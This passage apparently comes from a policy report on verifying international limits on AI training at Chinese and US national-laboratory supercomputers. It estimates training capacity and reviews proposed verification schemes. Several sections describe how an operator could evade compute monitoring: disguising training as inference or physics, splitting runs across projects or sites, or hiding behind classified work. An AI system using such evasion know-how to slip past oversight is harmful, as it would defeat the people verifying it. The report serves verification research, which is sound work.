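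The memory also suits simulation. Each processor can read its fastest memory at about 4 terabytes a second, which helps programs that spend much of their time waiting for data. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranks LineShine first on the HPCG benchmark, where memory speed limits performance, with a score 26 percent higher than El Capitan's.

The network may also hinder training. Lockwood inferred from the designers' diagram that nodes in the same frame (half a cabinet) can exchange data at full speed, but that the capacity between distant parts of the machine is less than a seventh as great. A simulation that mostly exchanges data between neighbouring patches can tolerate this, but a training run that has to combine results across the whole machine would probably slow down more.

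Accounts differ on whether LineShine supports 8-bit arithmetic, which developers increasingly use to speed up training. Lockwood says it doesn't, while Dongarra lists a peak of about 40 exa-operations a second. They probably disagree because Dongarra's figure covers 8-bit whole numbers, whereas 8-bit training normally uses floating-point numbers, a format the specification doesn't list.

LineShine's designers say it is for AI as well as simulation. Sun Yat-sen University, where chief designer Lu Yutong is a professor, argues that the built-in matrix units let ordinary processors run AI efficiently and avoid the delay of moving data to a separate GPU. Dongarra lists AI training among LineShine's supported uses. Because some AI work on the machine would therefore be expected, an operator would only have to explain its scale.

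The best test of training on LineShine is in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's model predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, which lets scientists simulate materials without a full quantum calculation each time. The largest version, with 11.5 billion parameters, ran on 20,480 nodes at 1.2 exaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, or 24 percent of peak. The team fully trained only the smallest version, with 1.09 billion parameters, and used the others to measure speed.

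Getting the machine to train well took considerable work, partly because PyTorch lacks some features on ordinary processors that it has on GPUs. The team set aside 5 of every 38 cores to handle communication and moved data into the fast memory before the other cores needed it. These and other changes cut a training step on the largest model from 40.7 seconds to 8.1. Tom's Hardware, citing a paper on the machine, reports that keeping the matrix units busy required redesigning much of the software around them. The second team to try will have an easier time, as on Frontier.

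In this openly declared project, the team counted about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for training the largest model on 30 million examples. One pass over their full set of 473 million would take about 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and about twenty passes would reach 10^24. The model trains in 32-bit arithmetic because the forces must be accurate enough for later simulations. A verifier who searched only for heavy use of 16-bit arithmetic would miss this training.

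### The more capable machine in the same paper

Zhou and colleagues also ran their model on a second computer, which they call China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, or CNIS. It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, about 45,000 in all. They list its peak as 1.5 exaflop/s in double precision and 21 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit peak is nearly twice LineShine's and almost 1.5 times Frontier's.

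CNIS would probably have ranked about sixth on the June 2026 list if it had reached the same share of its peak performance as Frontier, but it isn't in the top ten. The paper doesn't give the machine's location, power use or manufacturer. Its software is compatible with AMD's and its main processors seem to be x86, which suggests that Sugon and its chip affiliates made it, but this is only a guess.

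The table's capacity estimates for the three Chinese machines use the same formula as those for the American ones. The estimates for LineShine and CNIS assume a speed of 22 to 32 percent of the 16-bit peak, the range that the larger language-model tests achieved on Frontier. The Sunway estimate uses BaGuaLu's measured speed.

| Machine | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Assumed training speed (exaflop/s) | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
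|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway successor | 5.7 | 1.0 | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| LineShine | 10.9 | 2.4–3.5 | 3.3–4.8 days | 33–48 days | 11–16 months |
| CNIS | 21.2 | 4.7–6.8 | 1.7–2.5 days | 17–25 days | 6–8 months |

An inspector who knew only that a site drew 42.2 megawatts, and assumed Frontier's training speed per megawatt, would estimate LineShine's speed at 7.9 exaflop/s, more than twice the top of its range. Underestimating China's capacity would be a more serious mistake. An inspector who assumed that LineShine, the fastest listed machine in China, was also the country's most capable scientific machine for AI would overlook CNIS, which could probably finish the same run in about half the time. The CNIS figures are less certain, though, because Zhou and colleagues measured it only in 32-bit arithmetic, at 1.05 exaflop/s.

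There seems to be no detailed public account of a large language model trained from start to finish at the Shenzhen, Wuxi, Tianjin or Guangzhou centres in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that no such training took place, because a centre under sanctions might not publicise it. A centre that wanted a strong language model could also rent commercial hardware better suited to training it.

### What an outsider could learn without access

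Publications have been by far the best source, and some of their figures can be checked against each other. Zhou and colleagues gave LineShine 20,480 nodes in April 2026. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on brain simulation, gives 22,680, which matches the core count on the TOP500. Lockwood counted 184 frames of 128 nodes, or 23,552 nodes, from a slide of the network. The machine was growing during these months, so each figure may have been right at some point. Even if some were wrong, the highest is only 15 percent above the lowest, which is close enough for an estimate of training capacity.

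The power figure can be checked in a similar way. Dongarra gives 690 watts for each processor, so 45,360 processors would draw about 31 megawatts. That leaves a believable 11 megawatts for the rest of the system.

But scientists choose what to publish, and they would not submit a paper about a secret run for a prize. Published papers are therefore poor evidence of everything a machine was used for, even though they are good evidence of what it can do.

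Satellite images would add little at Shenzhen. LineShine's cabinets cover only 333 square metres, according to Dongarra's figures, and Lockwood places them on the middle floor, above the cooling equipment and below the storage. An analyst might estimate the site's maximum power from the transformers and outdoor cooling units. That would help to detect an expansion, but the images would not show which program was running.

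American officials could once use procurement records to trace NUDT's purchases, even those made under a false name, because it was buying American parts. A centre that buys Chinese processors, memory and network equipment leaves no such record with a foreign seller. The sanctions therefore hindered verification by encouraging China to build machines that are harder for outsiders to count.

Electricity data would be most useful for finding unlisted machines such as CNIS, since heavy power use at Shenzhen is already expected.

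### Who gets the computing time

The Shenzhen centre does not seem to publish a list of awards like INCITE's, and the public figures are totals. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) reports 22 large applications that each used more than 10 million cores, and more than 220 adapted software packages. Dongarra describes several of the large applications, including climate forecasts, earthquake simulations and an aircraft design study.

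These applications used very little of the machine's time unless they ran much longer than the published tests. A search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds occupied 20,480 nodes for 22.6 hours, or about 460,000 node-hours. LineShine can supply nearly 200 million node-hours a year. If all 22 applications had used the same amount, together they would have used about 5 percent of a year's supply. The rest may well have gone to ordinary research, testing and idle time, but outsiders have no list of projects to check this against.

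The centre must have internal records, since Dongarra describes a scheduler that manages job types and allocates resources. A verifier would have trouble finding independent records to compare them with. According to Shenzhen Government Online, Lu directs the national centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou, so records from Guangzhou would come from the same management.

A request for the logs would also revive an old grievance, which alone could lead a Chinese government to refuse inspection even if it had nothing to hide. People's Daily says that in the 1980s imported computers had to stand in transparent glass rooms, where foreigners held the keys and vetted all the data, and that the memory has long driven China to build its own computers.

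Foreign users would be the most promising witnesses. Lu has said that LineShine is open to international collaboration, and Lockwood met a researcher from outside China who was already using it productively. Foreign users would know how long their jobs waited and whether the machine was often unavailable, though they would see little of other people's work. Few American scientists are likely to be among them. One told Lockwood that a government watchdog checks everything his institution publishes for signs of collaboration with Chinese research centres.

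## 2023 to 2025: Proposals to verify limits on training, and how they treat scientific computing

With the host government's consent, a verifier could do much more than collect papers and estimate power use. From 2023, researchers designed checks that rival governments might accept as part of an agreement to limit AI training. They were thinking of commercial AI data centres, and most wrote only a few sentences about scientific computing. But much of the work at a national laboratory is simulation, so a method that doesn't work on simulations would leave much of the machine unchecked.

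### Snapshots of a model in training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out one of the first detailed schemes. (Chinchilla is a language model from Google's DeepMind.) A chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would pause the chip at random moments and copy whatever part of an AI model was in its memory. In Shavit's worked examples, this happens about once every ten days. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip would keep a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that copy. For each training run, the operator would also store a transcript containing the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints.

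Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript behind each hash. Repeating whole runs would cost too much, so they would load one checkpoint, train to the next and see whether the results nearly matched, since small hardware variations rule out an exact match. They would do this on a "trusted cluster", an isolated set of computers that both sides had vetted, so that the inspectors never saw the model or its data.

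Inspectors might need to check only a small sample of chips. For a 90 percent chance of catching a violation, Shavit's formula implies inspecting about 1,100 of Frontier's 37,888 cards a year if the limit is 10^24 FLOP, 110 if it is 10^25 and 10 if it is 10^26. These figures assume that the run continues to twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before the run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least a thousand chips a year, so one or two people could do the inspections.

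But this works only if the chips are training a model. During a climate simulation, their memory holds temperatures, pressures and winds, and there is no training transcript to check them against. Shavit sees "no straightforward way" to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing unrelated work such as climate modelling. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from the logging, and the scheme could verify only the rest.

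A national laboratory could reasonably ask to exempt most of its machine, whereas an AI company might need few exemptions. Exempting even a tenth of Frontier would leave 8.3 million node-hours a year unchecked, enough for a training run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Shavit mentions a possible solution in which every chip records its code and memory, and inspectors separate training from other work afterwards.

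### Re-running a simulation

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a verifier could develop a similar re-running test for work other than AI. It doesn't say how the test would apply to a simulation, so what follows is inference.

Simulations look well suited to the test because they already save restart files, which serve the same purpose as checkpoints. An inspector could load one restart file, run the program for a few hundred steps and compare the outcome with a later file. The rerun would have to be short, because tiny rounding differences grow quickly in a weather model. A laboratory might also present old results as new ones. To prevent that, the inspector could choose a small random change to the starting conditions. Shavit would similarly require every training run to begin from random numbers that inspectors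 can check.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Each Frontier node has 512 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a simulation that filled 4,000 nodes would occupy about 2 petabytes. That is nearly 150 times what the trillion-parameter model tested on Frontier needed, and no small trusted cluster could hold it. The inspectors could re-run a single patch of the grid if they had a record of the values that neighbouring patches sent to it. They could also supervise a re-run on the laboratory's machine, which is simpler but requires them to trust the laboratory's hardware.

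Re-running also requires the program and its inputs. These would be easy to provide for a climate model with public code, but a company with a proprietary project on Aurora might object to sharing them, and a weapons laboratory almost certainly would.

### Measurements from outside

Heim and colleagues are more optimistic. They think power use, network traffic and how busy the processors are would probably distinguish scientific computing from AI. They propose that a cloud company record these measurements for known programs on each type of hardware it rents out. The company would then ask large customers to declare their work, compare the declarations with the measurements and investigate doubtful cases.

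Heim and colleagues' main evidence is measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Classifiers trained on these measurements identified which of ten AI model designs a job was using with 95 percent accuracy. Because all ten designs were AI, the result is weak evidence about recognizing simulations. Heim and colleagues cite similar accuracy in studies of other supercomputer work, but list several reasons for caution. Researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, which probably made the software and data unrealistically uniform, and they used only a few kinds and sizes of hardware. An error rate of 5 percent could also be too high when each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

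Heim and colleagues expect a very large training run to use tens of thousands of processors, with fairly constant activity and little traffic to the outside world. These signs would not help identify training at a laboratory, because a big climate simulation could show all of them. The pattern of messages between processors, which they also list, looks more useful.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that outside measurements would work against a determined government. They estimate that an operator could disguise training as running a finished model by making it about 20 percent slower, a delay a state could accept. They give no figure for disguising training as physics computation, which might slow it by more or less than that.

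They also consider the size of a job a weak sign. A cloud company has many unrelated customers, so one that takes 20,000 processors for two months stands out. When a state runs the data centre, there is "effectively one customer", who can divide a large run into smaller jobs that look harmless, one after another or side by side. A laboratory director could in principle do the same by spreading a run over several projects, so adding up node-hours by project, the simplest way to read a job log, is less reliable. But the pieces would still have to exchange results or pass on checkpoints, so a verifier could look for projects that share large files or send each other steady traffic.

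Scher and Thiergart suggest making outside measurements more reliable by giving inspectors temporary access to the code. An inspector would watch an approved program run, record its power use and network traffic, and later check only that new measurements matched the recorded ones. This would probably suit a weather service with a fixed routine, but an inspector at Oak Ridge would constantly need to see new code.

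### A cap on communication

Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in a physical restriction. They would divide a data centre into pods of 128 chips. Connections inside each pod would be fast, but its link to the outside would be limited to 1 megabit a second. Inspectors could check the cables and switches, and watch them by camera, without seeing any code.

The figure comes from Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. During conventional training, each pod would have to send about 810 gigabytes of results every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. Running the finished model requires only text to pass in and out, at most about 85 kilobytes a second. Scher and Thiergart assume that better methods could reduce the training traffic ten-thousandfold, to 13 megabytes a second. Even then, their cap of 125 kilobytes a second (1 megabit) would slow training about a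 hundredfold while leaving enough bandwidth for the text.

They don't discuss how the cap would affect a simulation, but a rough calculation suggests that it would make one impractically slow. Suppose each pod holds a patch of atmosphere measuring 300 by 300 columns, with 100 levels and ten 64-bit quantities in every cell. If it sends one row of cells from each of its four edges at every step, it sends 9.6 megabytes per step. This takes less than a thousandth of a second at the 400 gigabits a second common in AI data centres, but 77 seconds under the cap. A ten-day forecast with ten-second steps would then take 77 days.

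The cap might even slow such a simulation more than the training it was meant to stop. Training can run for many steps before the pods compare results, but the simulation has to update each patch of atmosphere using its neighbours' current values at every step.

On Frontier, a pod of 128 cards would be 32 nodes. Small jobs would still run normally, but the largest would not. A laboratory could instead cap only part of its machine. If 60 percent of Frontier's nodes were in capped pods, the rest would supply 33 million node-hours a year, too few for a training run of 10^26 FLOP but enough for one of more than 5 × 10^25.

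Scher and Thiergart's other advice also fits laboratories badly. They recommend keeping AI computers separate from sensitive military sites and from other computers that use a lot of power, partly because heavy power use by other programs would make whole-building power readings useless. At El Capitan, weapons simulations and AI run at the same site and on the same processors.

They would also save effort by excluding chips that can't support large training runs. Under US export rules, this would exclude most general-purpose processors. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could move non-AI work to such processors. LineShine shows a weakness in both ideas, because it has only general-purpose processors but could probably complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in five to seven weeks. Any exclusion would have to depend on how fast a chip does low-precision arithmetic, regardless of how its maker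 classifies it.

### Six layers, and a billion dollars of weather

Baker and colleagues combine many of these ideas into six "layers", each meant to be able to verify an agreement on its own if fully developed. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers would reinforce one another because, for example, tampering with a power meter requires people who might reveal it.

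Scientific simulation complicates verification by technical instruments more than verification that relies on people. Someone has to compare the readings from a network tap or sensor with what a physics program would produce, while an engineer who works on the machine may already know that a supposed climate project is training a language model.

The paper also lists 15 weaker aids, including a "sanity check" on whether a declared activity makes sense for the organization. For example, it could be suspicious if an AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulation. The check requires almost no resources and might work on a company with no customers for forecasts. But a similar declaration from a weather or physics laboratory would be believable, because such laboratories exist to run simulations.

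A billion dollars would also buy a very large amount of computing. Elsewhere the paper prices an hour on an Nvidia H100 processor at $2. At that rate and at ordinary training speeds, $1 billion would pay for about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.6 million, which would be an unsurprising amount for a laboratory to spend on weather modeling.

At a laboratory, the check would have to compare the declaration with what its scientists normally do and produce. If a project that used a million node-hours a year suddenly declared six million, that would warrant questions about its new staff, data and results. This could expose a run of 10^25 FLOP on Frontier but is less likely to work on Aurora, where the same run is closer in size to an ordinary award. A run of 10^24 FLOP would pass the check on either machine.

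### Accounting for a year of computing

In another approach, called compute accounting, the verifier confirms enough legitimate work that too little time remains for a forbidden run, and so does not have to recognize one. For the American machines, the table gives the share of a year's node-hours that a verifier would have to confirm as legitimate or idle to rule out a run of each size within that year. It uses the training speeds estimated earlier.

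| Machine | To rule out 10^24 FLOP | To rule out 10^25 FLOP | To rule out 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | More than 99.3% | 93% | 32% |
| Aurora | More than 99.7% | 97% | 71% |
| El Capitan | 99.5–99.8% | 95–98% | 53–78% |

The figure in the last column looks achievable for Frontier. Its INCITE awards alone cover more than 40 percent of a year's node-hours, so confirming three-quarters of that work would be enough. Nothing in these proposals would confirm close to the 99.3 percent needed for the lowest limit.

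Baker and colleagues explain why precise estimates are hard even for AI workloads. One of their methods estimates the chip-hours a declared program needed by dividing its number of operations by the speed at which the chips should have run it. The result depends on the assumed efficiency, and they note that chips can run at anything from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their peak speed.

The training tests described earlier achieved 19 to 40 percent of peak, but simulations probably vary much more. If an inspector expected a program to reach 2 percent of peak and it reached 4, the work would take half the declared time, leaving the other half for something else. Timing a supervised re-run would narrow the uncertainty, but someone would have to do it for every large project.

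RAND's paper aims for less precision. It covers "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of advanced AI chips working for several months, and warns that sensors could miss smaller uses. A run of 10^24 FLOP, which would take Frontier two and a half days, falls below that scale. Baker and colleagues add that governments might find it practical to check only operations with hundreds of thousands of chips. No American laboratory machine has that many.

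### What laws and proposed limits cover

Existing rules would not require most laboratories to declare anything. The table lists three laws or orders and a proposed treaty that Scher and other colleagues published in 2025.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duty | Position of a government laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences; computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Report to the Commerce Department | Unclear: the duty to report models fell on companies, and contractors run most US national laboratories |
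| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | Probably outside, because states have little power over federal operations |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk | Notify the European Commission and manage the risks | Outside for models built solely for scientific research, and for systems used only for military or national security purposes |
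| Draft treaty (2025) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; declaration and monitoring from 10^22 | Keep to the ban and accept monitoring | Inside, because governments would be the parties |

Most of these machines fell below the American order's threshold for clusters. Frontier's 16-bit peak is about a seventh of that threshold, and JUPITER's 8-bit peak, at just over 40 exaflop/s, is less than half. El Capitan might have exceeded it, depending on how officials counted its low-precision operations. The lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, was much closer to the scale of laboratory work, since Frontier could do that many in about six hours.

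Europe's research exclusion covers much of what public supercomputers do. JUPITER could probably reach 10^25 FLOP in less than three weeks, but the Act would not cover a model that scientists trained there and used solely for research. It might apply if they later released the model for general use. None of the three enacted measures provides for inspectors to check what a computer is running.

The draft treaty would affect laboratories' open work far more. Its monitoring threshold is below the computation in several publicly described projects, including the language models trained on Aurora and the planned full training of the AERIS weather model. Monitors would become familiar with the laboratories' ordinary AI work, which could help them notice an unusual run, but they would also have to distinguish a forbidden run from many more permitted ones.

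### People and paperwork, or independent instruments

Some of these arguments support relying on declarations, inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors generous access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. An inspector who is allowed to read the code can see whether a program is training a model, and they think governments could arrange this within one to two years. They also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and note strong precedents for both.

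Baker and colleagues describe how such a programme might protect people in a country that watches its citizens closely. Every relevant employee would regularly visit a building that the verifier controls, for the same length of time, so that nobody could identify an informant from the visits. There they could privately compare the operator's declarations with what they knew. At Oak Ridge, the verifier might show a climate scientist the node-hours declared for that scientist's project.

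The case for independent instruments is that a secret project may have few staff, and they may be too loyal or frightened to report it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but they expect AI to reduce the number of staff needed, and a state could confine a secret project to a small, vetted group. A power meter or network tap under the verifier's control would at least provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

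However, these instruments are not ready, so a government that insisted on independent measurement would have to wait for them. Baker and colleagues expect governments to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, including how to build tamper-proof sensors. They consider the human layers the quickest to set up but can't say how reliable those would be.

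The choice between people and instruments also depends on the limit. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, declarations, job logs and private interviews would probably be enough for Frontier, because a run that broke the limit would take computing time from many scientists, who would notice. Under a limit of 10^24, neither approach looks adequate alone. Few people would notice the run, and it would fall within the margin of error of any sensor that has to estimate how hard a simulation should work the chips. Reading the code of every sizeable job might reveal such a run at an open laboratory. At Livermore, much of that code is secret, so inspectors would need instruments that could tell training from weapons simulation without revealing anything about the weapons.

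## 2025 to 2026: Laboratories build machines for AI and run models on classified networks

In November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme in which the US Energy Department and its laboratories use AI to speed up science. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that by July 2026 officials had chosen the first 278 projects and announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. The programme's consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies. The mission's official challenges include improving the power grid, detecting biological threats early and designing weapons faster.

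Genesis changed what a laboratory can plausibly declare, because AI training is now one of its machines' official purposes. In 2018 a training run on a laboratory machine was unusual enough to win a prize. An operator who wanted to hide a forbidden model would now only have to present it as one of many permitted ones, rather than disguise the training as physics.

Projects also increasingly combine simulation and training. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a loop in which AI helps design an experiment, a supercomputer simulates it, and the results become training data. Congress gave the department $150 million to build "transformational artificial intelligence models" with industry. At Oak Ridge, OLCF lets teams save simulation results from Frontier to shared storage and then train on them with a new machine called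 Lux. This helps an inspector a little, because a model said to be trained on Frontier's output should have matching files and jobs on Frontier.

### The Genesis machines

The programme has four main new machines, two at Oak Ridge and two at Argonne. The training times below assume that each processor has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 petaflop/s and achieves 32 percent of it, the same percentage as in the first language-model tests on Frontier.

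| Machine | Processors | Status in late 2026 | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (Oak Ridge) | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | Running | 3.6 days | 36 days | About a year |
| Equinox (Argonne) | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Due in 2026, but no sign that it is in service | 1.4 days | 14 days | 145 days |
| Solstice (Argonne) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell, or a newer type | Planned, with no public date | 3.5 hours | 1.4 days | 14 days |
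| Discovery (Oak Ridge) | AMD MI430X | Delivery in 2028 | – | – | – |

Lux arrived later than planned. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* scheduled it for early 2026, but StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* later gave October as the expected start for funded projects. On 16 November it entered the TOP500 in 14th place, at 0.22 exaflop/s in double precision. That is a sixth of Frontier's speed, but by the estimate above, Lux could train a model about 70 percent as fast as Frontier. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which Lux's processors do at twice the speed, might let it match Frontier.

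The status of the Argonne machines is less clear. In October 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy promised in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) that construction of Equinox would begin immediately and that the machine would arrive in 2026. The American Institute of Physics noted that the announcement gave no operating date for Solstice. In mid-2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages", and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* called them "in early stages of development".

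A May 2026 report on the website gentic.news contradicts this. It says Equinox was already "being stood up" and Solstice was switching to Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors. The site is a weak source, and Argonne's own pages are more reliable, though they may be out of date.

Published speeds for these machines can also mislead. NVIDIA gives Equinox and Solstice a combined 2,200 exaflop/s of "AI performance", or 20 petaflop/s per processor. That speed is for 4-bit arithmetic and is about eight times the chips' 16-bit speed. An inspector who used it in the capacity formula would badly overestimate the machines' capacity.

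Neither laboratory gave power figures when it announced the machines, but the processors' power ratings allow rough estimates. AMD rates the MI355X at 1.4 kilowatts, so Lux's processors would draw about 5.6 megawatts and the whole machine perhaps 8. A Blackwell processor draws a kilowatt or more, so Solstice would need well over 100 megawatts, which is more than twice LineShine's load and more than any simulation on Argonne's present machines could explain.

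A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take only about 4 percent of Solstice's computing time in a year. Solstice would therefore remove the main reason to expect large runs to be noticed, which is that they displace many scientists.

### How companies share the computing time

AMD is paying part of the cost of Lux, one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the company and the department, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). In return, half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to paid use. AMD takes some of this time for its own development and testing and makes some available to public or private partners. The other half goes to Genesis.

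A partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for six months. OLCF gives the example of a job on 400 nodes for eighteen days. At the training speed assumed above, that minimum would supply about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit in the 2025 draft treaty. The whole paid half could supply 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 570,000 node-hours on Frontier but only 43,000 on Lux, because each Lux node is much faster. An inspector who searched the job logs using a node-hour threshold set for Frontier would overlook such a run on Lux. Lux also assigns work through two systems. Slurm handles ordinary jobs, as on Frontier, while Kubernetes is better suited to services that run continuously, so the Slurm log alone would not show all the work done on the machine.

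Companies generally pay for proprietary time to keep their results private, so an outsider would have no fact sheet or paper to check. But paid projects leave contracts and invoices, and AMD would notice if time it had paid for went missing. A laboratory would find it difficult to hide a run in the paid half without a company's help. If the laboratory and the company worked together, they would control both sets of records.

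The department hasn't published a similar split for Solstice, and its announcement mentions only "shared computing power between government and industry". Discovery is a more conventional purchase through competitive bidding, so Oak Ridge will presumably control most of its computing time.

Some of the laboratories' AI work will run on companies' computers instead of their own. Oracle agreed to give Energy Department researchers immediate access to its AI computers while Argonne waited for Equinox. Burt reports that Microsoft is offering $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years. The American Science Cloud, a Genesis project, will connect computers at the laboratories and partner institutions so that scientists can train large models across them. A project could then split its training among Oak Ridge, Argonne and a company. A verifier who accounted for each site separately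 might find nothing above the limit, so they would have to add up the project's computing across all sites.

### Why "climate" no longer implies simulation

Climate projects on supercomputers now include training AI models, as two examples from 2025 show. AERIS, the weather model trained on Aurora, learns from decades of recorded weather to predict a later map of the atmosphere from an earlier one. ORBIT-2, trained on Frontier, learns to turn coarse climate maps into detailed ones. An operator could truthfully declare either training run as climate science.

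The table compares them with Llama 3.1, the Meta language model used earlier to set a limit on communication between chips.

| | AERIS | ORBIT-2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Recorded global weather | Climate and weather maps | About 15 trillion tokens of text |
| Parameters | 40 billion | Up to 10 billion | 405 billion |
| Processors | About 60,000 Intel GPUs | 32,768 AMD GPUs | About 16,000 Nvidia H100s |
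| Speed (exaflop/s) | 10.2 | Up to 1.8 | About 6.5 |
| Total training (FLOP) | About 5.5 × 10^23, at the planned length | – | About 4 × 10^25 |

AERIS, a weather model, used more processors than Meta's Llama 3.1 and ran faster, so an inspector who saw only a short sample of each run could easily conclude that AERIS was more worrying. The runs differed much more in length, since AERIS needed about 15 hours at full speed and Llama 3.1 would have taken more than two months without interruptions.

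The two models' total FLOP differ by a factor of about 70 today, but scientists could build a larger weather model. Training data is a better guide to whether a model is general-purpose. A larger AERIS would still produce weather maps, and it couldn't write software or answer questions about chemistry.

The program's file use would show traces of the data. A quarter-degree global map has about a million points, and forty years of data at six-hour intervals make about 58,000 maps. If each point takes as much computation as a token does in a language model, 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough to read the whole collection nearly forty times. Developers of large language models usually train on most of their text only once. Repeated reading of a well-known weather archive would therefore support a declaration like AERIS's.

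An inspector could also ask for the finished model, count its parameters and test its forecasts against past weather. Accurate forecasts would show that the laboratory had trained a weather model, but not that all the declared computing had gone into it. The inspector would still need to estimate how much computing the training took.

These checks work less well for scientific models that learn from text. The report on gentic.news mentions a model trained on 1.5 million physics papers. At perhaps 10,000 tokens a paper, that is 15 billion tokens, a thousandth of the amount used to train Llama 3.1. Training a language model only on physics papers would therefore take little compute, and a declaration of 10^25 FLOP for one would be suspicious. But developers often start with a general-purpose language model, which already handles language and reasoning, and train it further on scientific material.

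The U.S. Department of Energy expects researchers to use Equinox and Solstice to train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science" with Megatron-Core, Nvidia's software for training very large language models. Here "science" describes only the models' intended use, so the training run could have the same data, software and size as a company's.

### Machines that moved to classified work

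Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico built a smaller supercomputer called Venado in 2024. In its first year, scientists used it for research on materials, disease and the power grid. Early in 2025 the laboratory moved it to a classified network, as planned, where its work includes studying how plutonium ages. Livermore also moved El Capitan to a classified network that year, after an initial period of unclassified science, to run the weapons simulations for which the government had bought it.

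On 28 August 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration announced that Venado was running OpenAI's latest o-series reasoning models (*NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. Researchers at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, share Venado.

Both announcements describe using finished models and don't mention training one, so it would be wrong to cite Venado as a case of secret training. CSIS points out that putting frontier AI inside the laboratories would let them train models as well as test them, but its example from Los Alamos also involves only running OpenAI's models.

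Venado would also be slow for a large training run. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper processors. At 32 percent of their peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take two weeks, 10^25 nearly five months and 10^26 almost four years.

OpenAI's arrival still affects verification because running a language model keeps the processors' matrix units busy in low precision, which gives a classified site an innocent explanation for sensor readings that would once have stood out. Legitimate work will probably produce such readings more often. The U.S. Department of Energy already deploys AI test systems for open, controlled and classified data, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. In October 2025 Los Alamos chose HPE and Nvidia to build two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers*.

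When a machine moves to classified work, outsiders can still see most of the records of its size but few of the records of what it does.

| Record | On an open machine | On a classified machine |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, benchmark speed and power | Public | Often still public, as for El Capitan |
| Project titles, leaders and node-hours | Public for the main award programmes | Secret |
| Job histories and lists of running jobs | Some centres publish them | Secret |
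| Papers that acknowledge computing time | Hundreds a year at a large centre | Few, and only after a security review |
| Users who could answer questions | Scientists at many institutions and in many countries | Staff with security clearances |
| The utility's electricity records | Held outside the laboratory | Still held outside the laboratory |

An outsider can therefore still estimate how large a training run El Capitan could support. But outsiders can no longer use the checks that worked best at open laboratories, such as asking a chemist whether the log showed the right node-hours. Electricity records are still available, but weapons simulations would explain the load they show.

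### The secrecy objection, and what arms control offers in reply

A weapons laboratory has good reason to refuse inspection even if it is obeying every rule, because the input to a weapons simulation describes the weapon. Even a job log without the inputs could be revealing, since a sudden month of very large jobs might suggest that designers had found a fault in the stockpile. At Los Alamos, inspectors would also be close to OpenAI's model, which the company wants to protect.

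CSIS warns that a cyber intrusion into such a site, even one aimed only at AI secrets, could look like reconnaissance of nuclear systems and provoke a much harsher response. This risk is a reason to prefer agreed inspections to spying, as long as the two governments can find a kind of inspection that reveals little.

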